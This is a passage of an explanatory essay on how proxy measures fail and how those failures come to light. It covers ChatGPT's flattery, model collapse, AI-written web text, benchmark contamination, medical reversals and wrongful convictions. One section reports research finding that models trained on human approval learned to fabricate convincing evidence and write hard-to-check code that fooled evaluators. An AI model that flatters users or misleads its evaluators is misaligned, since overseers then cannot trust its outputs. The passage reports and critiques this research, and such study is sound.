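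Outside researchers provide a better check, because OpenAI does not train its models on their judgments. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, mentions two outside studies. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

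TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a disagreement among Reddit users over whether ChatGPT now flatters people less or only less noticeably. In a small test, its journalist suggested to ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT agreed "with part of that". When the journalist suggested the opposite in a new conversation, ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes." One such test can't settle the matter, but bias this mild would be unlikely to provoke the outcry that ended the April update.

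Users' approval of GPT-4o also delayed its retirement. OpenAI removed the model, then restored it for paying users after many complained, according to Telecinco's *ChatGPT apaga, definitivamente, su modelo de lenguaje más polémico* (2026). Some people had cried and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. By October, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits against the company alleging harm from GPT-4o, though the suits do not establish that the model caused the harm.

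### Whether approval training makes errors harder to spot

Users caught the April update because its flattery was crude. Quick correction would be much less likely if models trained on approval also learned to hide their errors from the people who judge them, as Christiano expected more capable systems to do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

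The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the reading task, they used one reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers and another based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with 10 minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether the model had produced an answer or program before or after training.

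| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All misjudgements, before | All misjudgements, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers became hardly any more accurate. They had, however, become harder to check. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test the evaluators thought of writing. The evaluators had lost no skill and spent at least as long on the later answers.

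But the experiment has a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passages. The model being trained received passages cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

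Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers would have fooled people more often. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but doubt that this explains most of the programming result.

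The original researchers defend their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They point out that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that real raters often have no time to check a long source. The second point has some merit, because raters are least able to check answers on the hardest questions. But it does not justify hiding the passage from the model answering the question. The reading results therefore show what approval training can do when a model has little chance of being right, but provide little evidence about ordinary training.

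Both groups could measure accuracy only because the reading questions came with an answer key, which other people had written without a time limit. A developer who had only the three-minute verdicts would have seen approval rise and concluded that the model had improved.

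## Keeping human-written text and unseen tests as AI changes both

Besides ratings and answer keys, AI developers depend on people for text to train language models and questions to test them. Most of the training text comes from the web, where AI now writes much of the new text. Test questions, which the models should not have seen, lose their value once developers train on them or keep choosing models by their scores on them.

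### How models trained on other models lose rare material

Suppose one sentence in a collection of 100 mentions a rare disease. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 sentences of its own. Each has a 1 percent chance of mentioning the disease, so there is a 37 percent chance that none does. In that case, a second model trained only on the new sentences would never mention the disease, and neither would any model trained on its output. Even if the first model happens to mention it two or three times, later models can still lose it. If each model writes 100 sentences to train the next, the chance that the disease has permanently disappeared rises to about 53 percent by the second generation and 84 percent by the tenth. A subject that fills half the sentences would almost certainly remain after ten generations.

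Researchers call this narrowing model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, when models lose rare material, from a late stage, when their output barely resembles the original data. They prove that in an idealized case like the one above, the process ends with a single item repeated forever. Real models also introduce errors, because they are too small to represent everything in the data or because training is imperfect, and the next model learns those errors too.

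Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After training on the articles, the model scored 34 on articles it had not seen. Each generation then wrote continuations of its training passages, and the next generation trained on those. When the researchers kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

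The researchers could measure this decline because they still had real articles for comparison. Later generations produced more and more text to which the first model assigned the highest probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. A developer who judged the output by the first model's estimates could have mistaken much of the narrowing for an improvement.

### Adding generated text to the original

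On the real web, new pages join old ones instead of replacing them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether this makes a difference. They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a collection of the same size. The next model was trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far.

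The smallest model started with a prediction error of 1.82. When new stories replaced old ones, the error rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When the stories accumulated instead, it fell to 1.74 by the fourth generation. Replacing the stories with a synthetic collection as large as the accumulated one still raised the error to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so quantity alone does not explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote it.

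They also proved a similar result for linear regression, in which each model fits a simple formula to noisy data and then generates new noisy data from it. If c is the first model's average squared error, the error of the nth model is

replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Every generation adds new noise. If the new data replace the old, all of that noise affects the next model. If the data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the fit 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum of these 1/n² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

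| Generation | Replacing | Replacing with a growing synthetic set | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1c | 1c | 1c |
| 4 | 4c | 2.08c | 1.42c |
| 10 | 10c | 2.93c | 1.55c |
| 100 | 100c | 5.19c | 1.63c |

Accumulating data keeps the error from growing without limit, but a model can still end up with 64 percent more error than one trained only on the original data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites work in which the final model was worse when trained with accumulated synthetic data than with real data alone. The story-writing models improved instead, perhaps because they trained for more steps as the collection grew.

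A good average can also hide the loss of rare details. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained another kind of model on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, later models still generated both men and women, but the faces no longer seemed to have glasses or accessories. The models could still reproduce glasses when given a real photograph, but someone learning only from the generated faces would have found few examples of them.

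### What later studies add

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Researchers looking at the same graph had disagreed about whether a model had collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues think a general breakdown is unlikely, because developers keep their old data and filter what they add. They still expect models to lose some rare material, though nobody knows how much or how quickly.

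In the idealized process, the time until only one item remains grows in proportion to the amount of data. People have published about a quadrillion tokens (words or parts of words), so Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. But the rarest items in a larger collection are just as easily lost. Something that occurs once in a quadrillion tokens has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the next sample of that size, the same chance the disease had with 100 sentences.

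*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, in which as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the proof about accumulation, because a model's error can stay below a limit without continuing to fall.

The origin of the synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all of it comes from models with stable sources, but it collapses if any chain of training data connects it to a model without a stable source.

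Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Training only on model-written textbooks gave clearly worse results than training on web text. The difference may arise because rephrasing a page keeps most of its subject matter. The study covered only one generation of synthetic text, so it did not test repeated rephrasing by later models.

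### How much of the web AI writes

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh real data. How easily they can find such data depends on how much of the web people still write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

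Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used archived pages from before 2022 as a control. Because hardly anyone was publishing AI text then, nearly every page the software flagged was a false alarm. Estimating how often the software flags human writing would have been much harder without these pages.

Estimates of how much of the web is written with AI still differ widely. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026. A month later, Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33 percent for pages only in English. Both groups used Common Crawl and a detector called Open Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues added a second detector for English and corrected for false alarms and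 missed pages. This difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Both studies found that the share was growing rapidly.

AI text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified about 35 percent of English websites newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew Research Center, which published their study, notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random selection.

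Dolezal and colleagues also looked for signs that the web was becoming more uniform. AI-written sites resembled one another more in meaning than other sites did, with an average similarity score of 0.070 compared with 0.053. They found no significant fall in factual accuracy or in the variety of writing styles as AI text became more common, but they had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a small change.

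### Archives of text from before ChatGPT

Developers who want human writing can still use text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Common Crawl, which has scanned the web regularly since 2008, and the Internet Archive both keep dated copies of pages. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of text from before AI writing spread. He named it after low-background steel, which scientists value for sensitive radiation detectors because it was made before nuclear tests contaminated the air. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, leading AI companies have already collected large amounts of older text. Shumailov and colleagues worry that this gives the first companies an advantage over later ones.

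Old archives contain nothing about later events, so developers also need recent human text. They could look for it where AI writing is rarest. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on about 6 percent of pages on American government and university domains, compared with 29.5 percent on .com. It was also less common on the sites best connected to the rest of the web (11.6 percent) than on the least connected (27.5 percent).

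But the least connected sites include those of small businesses and local organizations, as well as people's personal pages. A developer who left them out would avoid a lot of AI text but also discard much of the unusual human writing that is lost first in model collapse. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that writers could instead prove their authorship cryptographically when they publish, so that developers wouldn't have to rely on detectors. This would help only with future text, and only if many people took part.

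### How a test stops being evidence

A test set is a set of questions held out from training. Developers use it to estimate how well a model would answer new questions of the same kind. The estimate is sound as long as nothing about the model depends on the test.

Contamination occurs when test questions enter the training data, perhaps because someone posted them online and a developer later collected the page. The model can then repeat memorized answers, and its score rises for much the same reason that coached pupils' scores do.

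Choosing models by their scores can do similar damage even if no model has trained on the questions. Suppose each of 20 models would answer 70 percent of all possible questions correctly. On a random test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a model's score about 1.4 points away from 70. If these differences are independent across models, the highest score will be nearly 73 on average. A developer who selects the top scorer gets a model no better than the others, and can select for luck again by testing 20 variations of it.

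The same thing can happen in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit one version after another and see each one's score on the same hidden data. Hardt (2015) notes in *The reusable holdout* that scores often keep rising after true performance has stopped improving. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an extreme case in a research paper of the same name, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen as if by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time.

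A simulated analyst took the 500 measurements that happened to correlate most strongly with the labels in the training data, kept those that also correlated in the same direction in the test data, and combined them into a prediction rule. The rule seemed to be right more than 63 percent of the time on the test data, but it was right only 50 percent of the time on fresh data.

### The reusable holdout

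Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls access to the test set. The analyst proposes something to measure, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates the value on both the training set and the test set.
2. It checks whether the two values differ by more than a threshold, such as 0.04, with a little random noise added.
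3. If they are close enough, it returns the training value, which the analyst could already calculate.
4. If they are too far apart, it returns the test value with some random noise added.

Most answers therefore reveal only that the training value was about right. In a longer paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show why short answers are safer. Suppose any model chosen without looking at the test set has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a badly misleading score. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 sequences, so they can lead a given analyst to at most 1,024 models. The chance that any of those models gets a badly misleading score is at most about one in a million. Thirty such answers can form about a billion sequences, which raises that upper limit to about 100% and so guarantees nothing. Exact scores raise the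 limit much faster, since a score on 10,000 questions can take 10,001 values and three such scores can form about a trillion sequences.

The noise hides how much any single test example contributed to an answer. An analyst can still learn what is true of the examples in general, but learns very little about the quirks of individual examples that they would need to fit a model to the test. Computer scientists developed this technique, called differential privacy, to protect people's records.

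The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as most findings pass the check. The number of false findings it can expose grows roughly with the square of that size, so a test set ten times as large can expose about 100 times as many. In the coin-toss simulation, Thresholdout prevented the inflated result. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the measurements a real relation to the labels, the analyst could still find a good prediction rule.

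These guarantees assume that the training and test examples come independently from the same unchanging population. They also require the test set to stay out of training. If a model has memorized the test questions, it will do well on both sets, and Thresholdout will show that the two scores agree.

### Private and renewed tests in 2026

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) report in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that by mid-2026 AI models had largely saturated the leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Once several models answer almost every question correctly, a benchmark can no longer show which is better, even if nobody has seen the questions. Researchers usually respond by creating a new benchmark.

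Benchmark makers can keep a benchmark useful for longer by keeping its questions secret or replacing them regularly. Secrecy reduces accidental contamination, but a company that can test as many models as it likes can still pick its luckiest score. If it tests 20 versions and publishes only the best result, it has the same advantage as the developer with 20 equally good models. Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence that undisclosed private testing has helped a few companies on public leaderboards. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions for mistakes. Developers may also keep a signal out of training so that it remains useful for checking.

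Researchers can measure how far an old test has deteriorated by writing a new one and comparing scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic problems that developers had long used, with about 1,000 new human-written problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. The leading models of the time lost little, so the old test had understated their lead over weaker models.

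A fresh test of image recognition gave more reassuring results. Researchers had repeatedly used the same test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, though the team thought the new photographs were probably slightly harder. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and improvements on the old test carried over to the new one. If years of selection had mainly rewarded luck, the newest models should have lost their lead. The new test therefore confirmed the progress shown on the old one, but not the exact scores.

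Benchmarks can also reduce the variety of research. Lotfi and colleagues recall that around the end of the 1990s, a method called support vector machines did better than neural networks on benchmarks, and the field shifted its attention to it. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, helped by larger datasets and faster chips. Lotfi and colleagues want long-term funding and separate venues for work that cannot yet compete on benchmarks. Their historical examples are all ideas that survived, so we cannot tell from them how many useful ideas researchers abandoned.

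### Whether old text and secret tests stay representative

An archive from 2022 will always show how people wrote up to 2022, but it becomes a poorer guide to current writing. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as common on web pages since 2023, and that certain words typical of AI, such as "delve", had more than doubled in use. AI-written pages may account for much of this, but people who read a lot of AI text may also start to write like it. Detectors calibrated on old human text could then wrongly flag their writing as AI-generated more often. Visokay and colleagues allow for such a change in their calculations, but its size can't be measured from the old pages. Archives can preserve rare material and provide a fixed comparison, but developers still need new writing that they can show people wrote.

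Secret tests also become outdated. A set of programming problems from 2022 may remain unseen, but it becomes less and less relevant to the work programmers want AI to do. If test makers replace the problems, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

Unlike schools, AI developers can get around this by storing an old model and testing it again, unchanged, years later. Suppose an old model scored 80 on the old test and 70 on the new one, and a new model scores 85 on the new test. The old model's score could have dropped because the new questions are harder or because contamination had inflated its first score. In either case, the new model is 15 points better on the new questions, provided neither model has seen them and the developer did not choose the new model by its score on them.

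## What survived in each case, and the cases nobody could have recorded

AI developers can store an old model and test it again years later. Few people in the other cases had planned ahead like that, and many relied on evidence that someone had kept for another reason.

| Case | Proxy | Removed from view | Evidence that survived | Who held it | Delay before people accepted the fault | Correction |
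|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German spruce | Timber volume | Soil, undergrowth, the old mixed forest | Growth records, long-term plots, some mixed stands | State foresters | About a century | Slow and partial |
| Northern cod | Trawlers' catch per hour | Thinning outside the dense shoals | Research surveys, inshore fishers' experience | Fisheries department, fishers | About 12 years | Estimate corrected in 1989, fishery closed in 1992 |
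| Heart rhythm drugs | Extra heartbeats | Deaths caused by the drugs | A new randomized comparison | A public research institute | About 3 years | Within weeks for two drugs |
| School tests | State test scores | Learning the tests skipped | NAEP | Federal statistics agency | A few years among researchers | Law relaxed after 14 years, some inflation remains |
| Dairy cattle | Milk yield | Effect of breeding on fertility | An unselected herd, calving dates | A university, USDA | About 30 years | Yes, but fertility has not fully recovered |
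| Self-confirming prognoses | Predicted survival | How untreated patients would have fared with treatment | Patients whom other doctors treated | Hospitals that disagreed | Unknown | In some hospitals |
| Refitted risk scores | Illness among scored patients | Risk without the score | None, unless some patients go unscored | Health services | Unknown | A stopgap in Scotland |
| ChatGPT update | Users' approval | Flattery | The previous model, users' memories | OpenAI, users | 4 days | Yes, though some flattery remained |
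| AI text and tests | Fit to AI-written text, scores on familiar tests | Rare material, unseen questions | Old archives, private and new tests | Web archives, test makers | Years for popular tests | Test makers keep replacing tests |

The rows on prognoses and refitted risk scores are based largely on proofs and simulations. The delays are approximate because they depend on the chosen start date and on whose acceptance counts. For example, inshore fishers were already disputing the cod estimates in 1986, but the department did not abandon them until 1989.

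### Four kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence was available all along, but the people in charge ignored it or gave it too little weight. Canada's surveys recorded the cod thinning out, foresters criticized pure spruce in the 1880s, and OpenAI's testers thought the new model felt slightly off. Keeping more records would not have helped much in these cases. However, ignored warnings seem more convincing in hindsight. The fishers were right about the official figures but wrong about when the decline began, and anyone who acted on every alarm would also have acted on the 1980s fears that pollution was killing Germany's forests.

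Other evidence, such as calving dates and pre-ChatGPT web pages, was archived but went unused until someone had a reason to look at it. Archives are often cheap because people keep them for everyday purposes, but most contain only what somebody chose to record. The Minnesota herd is an exception because researchers can still examine its living cows for things nobody recorded.

When no record exists, an experiment can sometimes supply the missing evidence. The heart drug investigators needed only a placebo and patients willing to risk taking it. This works if people can suspend the practice in some cases, but it can become impossible if they wait too long. Doctors who have relied on a risk score for decades, for example, may no longer be able to show how they would manage without one.

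Some evidence is lost for good. Nobody can now find out how many hours most inshore crews fished in the 1980s, what American 17-year-olds would have scored on the long-term test in 2025, or whether a particular coma patient would have woken if doctors had continued life support. Researchers can estimate these from similar cases but cannot check the estimates.

### What goes with a long delay

Of everything in the table, slow outcomes are most clearly associated with long delays in noticing the fault. Spruce takes 80 years to mature, and the fault took about a century to show. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. The heart drugs are an exception, because they killed people within months but ordinary practice did not reveal that the drugs were responsible.

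Uniform practice also seems to delay the correction of a measure. Almost every American Holstein had ancestors chosen for milk, which left few other cows for comparison. Hospitals, however, disagreed about treating babies born at 22 weeks, so they could learn from one another. German forestry fits this pattern less well, because foresters kept planting spruce even though some mixed stands survived.

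An independent measure exposed Kentucky's inflated reading scores after two years. Canada also had an independent measure of its cod, a survey, but for a while the survey made the estimates worse.

Power over critics mattered most once the fault was known. Canada's fisheries minister set a much higher cod quota than the scientists advised, and Congress drew on Texas's testing system despite warnings about its inflated scores. Nobody silenced critics in dairy breeding, but correction still took a long time, partly because geneticists could not yet say which bulls to avoid.

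These four features often occur together, so nine cases are too few to show how much each contributes.

### Why known failures are a biased sample

Every failure in the table left enough evidence for someone to recognize it. If a proxy had failed and all the evidence had disappeared, nobody could have recorded the case. This undermines a defence of continual correction based on the faults that people have found and repaired.

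Suppose two countries each use 100 faulty proxies. In the first, people notice 90 of the faults and repair 72. In the second, they notice 10 and repair 8. A historian in either country who lists the known faults will find that people repaired 80 percent of them, but the share of all faults repaired is 72 percent in the first country and 8 percent in the second. More diligent historians would do no better, because nobody can work out from a list of noticed faults what share went unnoticed, just as nobody could work out the value of undergrowth from plots that had none.

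Pessimists have the same problem, because a list of 10 known faults is compatible with 90 hidden ones or with none. An invented example, such as the hospital whose model confirms itself, shows that a fault can stay hidden but not how often this happens. If someone treats missing evidence as a sign of how thoroughly it was destroyed, no observation could count against their theory.

The cases are also unrepresentative because researchers tend to study failures that are large, surprising and well documented. This favours places with research stations, public statistics or a university that keeps an unprofitable herd of cows. Losses that nobody counted, such as the German villagers' fodder, get less attention.

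A better approach is to test established practices systematically, whether or not anyone has noticed faults in them. If people usually notice faults in the ordinary course of their work, such tests should rarely find new ones.

### How often established medical practices fail a test

Medicine has the most data of this kind. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed all the original research the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. They counted an existing practice as overturned when a study found it no better than a lesser treatment. Of 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested one that doctors already used. Of those, 146 (40.2 percent) overturned the practice and 138 (38.0 percent) upheld it. The remaining 79 were inconclusive, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering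 no net benefits* (2013). The overturned practices included stents for most patients with stable coronary disease and hormone therapy meant to protect women's hearts after menopause.

In an editorial accompanying the study, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis called the reversals success stories. That is fair, since researchers ran the trials and published the results. But doctors had been using all 146 practices without discovering that they did not help, so deliberate testing deserves more of the credit than everyday experience.

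*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the count to 3,017 randomized trials, drawn from two other leading journals from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal from 2011. Of these, 1,644 tested an established practice. The researchers found 415 apparent reversals, removed 19 that systematic reviews contradicted, and kept 396, or 24 percent of the tests. They did not report separately how many practices were upheld and how many results were inconclusive. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals. For the rest, reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

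The fall from 40 to 24 percent may reflect how the two teams classified tests rather than an improvement in medicine. Reversals made up 11 percent of all tests, including tests of new practices, in the first study and 13 percent in the second. But the share of tests that the teams classed as tests of an established practice doubled, from 27 to 54 percent. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that someone used it outside a trial, even if few doctors had adopted it. Reviewers of the paper worried that this was too permissive.

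Two newer studies cover particular specialties. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* covers six journals from 2015 to 2019. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) covers three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

| Study | Tests of established practices | Overturned | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
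| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 40% | 38% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 24% | Not reported separately |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years*, digestive and liver disease | 212 | 25% | Not reported |
| Haslam and colleagues, cancer | 495 | 13% | Not reported |

Haslam and colleagues also found that the overturned cancer practices had been in use for a median of at least nine years before the trial that overturned them, and one had been in use for 50. Industry helped fund 41 percent of these trials, compared with 78 percent of cancer trials in general. Companies have little reason to test a product that doctors already buy, so much of this work falls to public and charitable funders.

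Doctors may also keep using a practice after a trial has overturned it. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 129 guidelines published between 1990 and 2019 and found only 11 cases in which a society withdrew a recommendation without replacing it. Trials in the same specialty produced 52 reversals in five years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guidelines may never have recommended some of the overturned practices. Still, they suggest that official advice changes more slowly than the evidence.

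### Which practices researchers choose to test

None of these percentages applies to medicine as a whole. The neurologist Steven Novella points out in Science-Based Medicine that researchers usually test an established practice because they already doubt it. Prominent journals may also prefer to publish reversals. Both tendencies would make the overturned share too high. But companies and researchers often leave disappointing trials unpublished, which would make the share too low. The cancer drug olaratumab is missing from Haslam and colleagues' list, although its maker withdrew it after a large trial found no survival benefit.

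The share of practices found useless can depend heavily on which ones are tested. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices and have doubts about 100 of them. If 40 percent of the doubtful practices and 5 percent of the trusted ones are useless, the overall share is 8.5 percent. If the trusted practices are no better than the doubtful ones, it is 40 percent. Trials of only the doubtful practices would give the same result in both cases.

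The practices that nobody tests could include some of the worst, even though many trusted practices are probably better than less trusted ones. Doctors usually need evidence to start doubting a practice, and they get little of it when they treat every patient the same way. They may also consider a trial unethical, as some ethicists did when the heart drug investigators proposed a placebo group.

Researchers can follow a fixed set of findings to avoid favoring those already in doubt. Novella cites a study of 408 trial results relevant to primary care. Later evidence had reversed 35 of them, or 9 percent. This is the most reassuring figure available, though a finding can also remain unreversed because nobody has retested it.

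*Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive care practices that had been tested in randomized trials. Researchers had repeated the test for only 66 of them, and for 56 percent of those the new result was inconsistent with the original. If the other 92 were also retested, the share of all 158 with inconsistent results could range from about 23 percent, if every new result matched the original, to about 82 percent, if none did.

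Medical proxies themselves have a similar gap in their evidence. Emory University reports that a team led by its epidemiologist Joshua Wallach examined 37 surrogate markers that the FDA lists as possible measures for trials in chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the team found no published meta-analysis testing whether a drug's effect on the marker is associated with its effect on patients' health. These 22 markers may still be good proxies.

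### Audits of social programmes and criminal convictions

The US government has commissioned randomized trials of 13 entire federal programmes, according to Straight Talk on Evidence. Eleven of them, including Head Start preschools and Job Corps training, either had no significant effect on their main targets or produced small benefits that soon faded. Of the other two, a residential programme for high-school dropouts raised earnings by 20 percent in the last year of the study, and job training for poor adults raised them by 5 to 10 percent. Most of the 13 had long had support from both parties, so such support was evidently a poor guide to whether they worked. But a programme with a weak average effect can still include good local projects, and officials did not choose the 13 programmes at random.

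An audit in Virginia came much closer to a random sample. Under state policy, officials had destroyed almost all forensic evidence from criminal cases of the 1970s and 1980s. But the forensic analyst Mary Jane Burton and colleagues she trained had taped or stapled swabs and pieces of stained clothing into their paper files, which survived. After DNA tests on some of these samples cleared several people, the governor ordered tests on all of them in 2005, whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent.

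In *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) analysed 231 convictions in cases involving sexual assault where DNA testing gave a clear answer. In 12.6 percent, the DNA supported a claim of wrongful conviction. After adjusting for cases without a clear answer, they estimated a rate of 11.6 percent. The laboratory had assigned cases to its analysts at random, so Burton's habit created a nearly unbiased sample. However, the researchers added five earlier exonerations that had helped prompt the testing. If all five are among the 231, leaving them out would lower the unadjusted rate to about 11 percent.

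*New Study Estimates Rate of False Convictions at 11.6%* (Gross, 2017) gives two other reasons why the estimate may be too high. Some people whom the DNA excluded may still have been guilty, and police may not have sent samples to the laboratory when guilt was clearer. Gross thinks the rate of false convictions for serious felonies in general is between 1 and 5 percent.

Even a rate in that range would mean that most wrongful convictions never come to light. American courts convict about a million people of felonies each year, so if 2 percent are innocent, that is 20,000 wrongful convictions a year. The national registry of exonerations listed 2,134 people over 29 years, or about 74 a year. The registry lists only corrected mistakes, so anyone who judged the courts by it alone would conclude that they correct all their mistakes.

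Gross notes that DNA testing is possible in only a small minority of crimes. If a mistaken witness sends someone to prison for a robbery in which the robber left no trace, there is no sample to keep, and an audit like Virginia's could not count the error.
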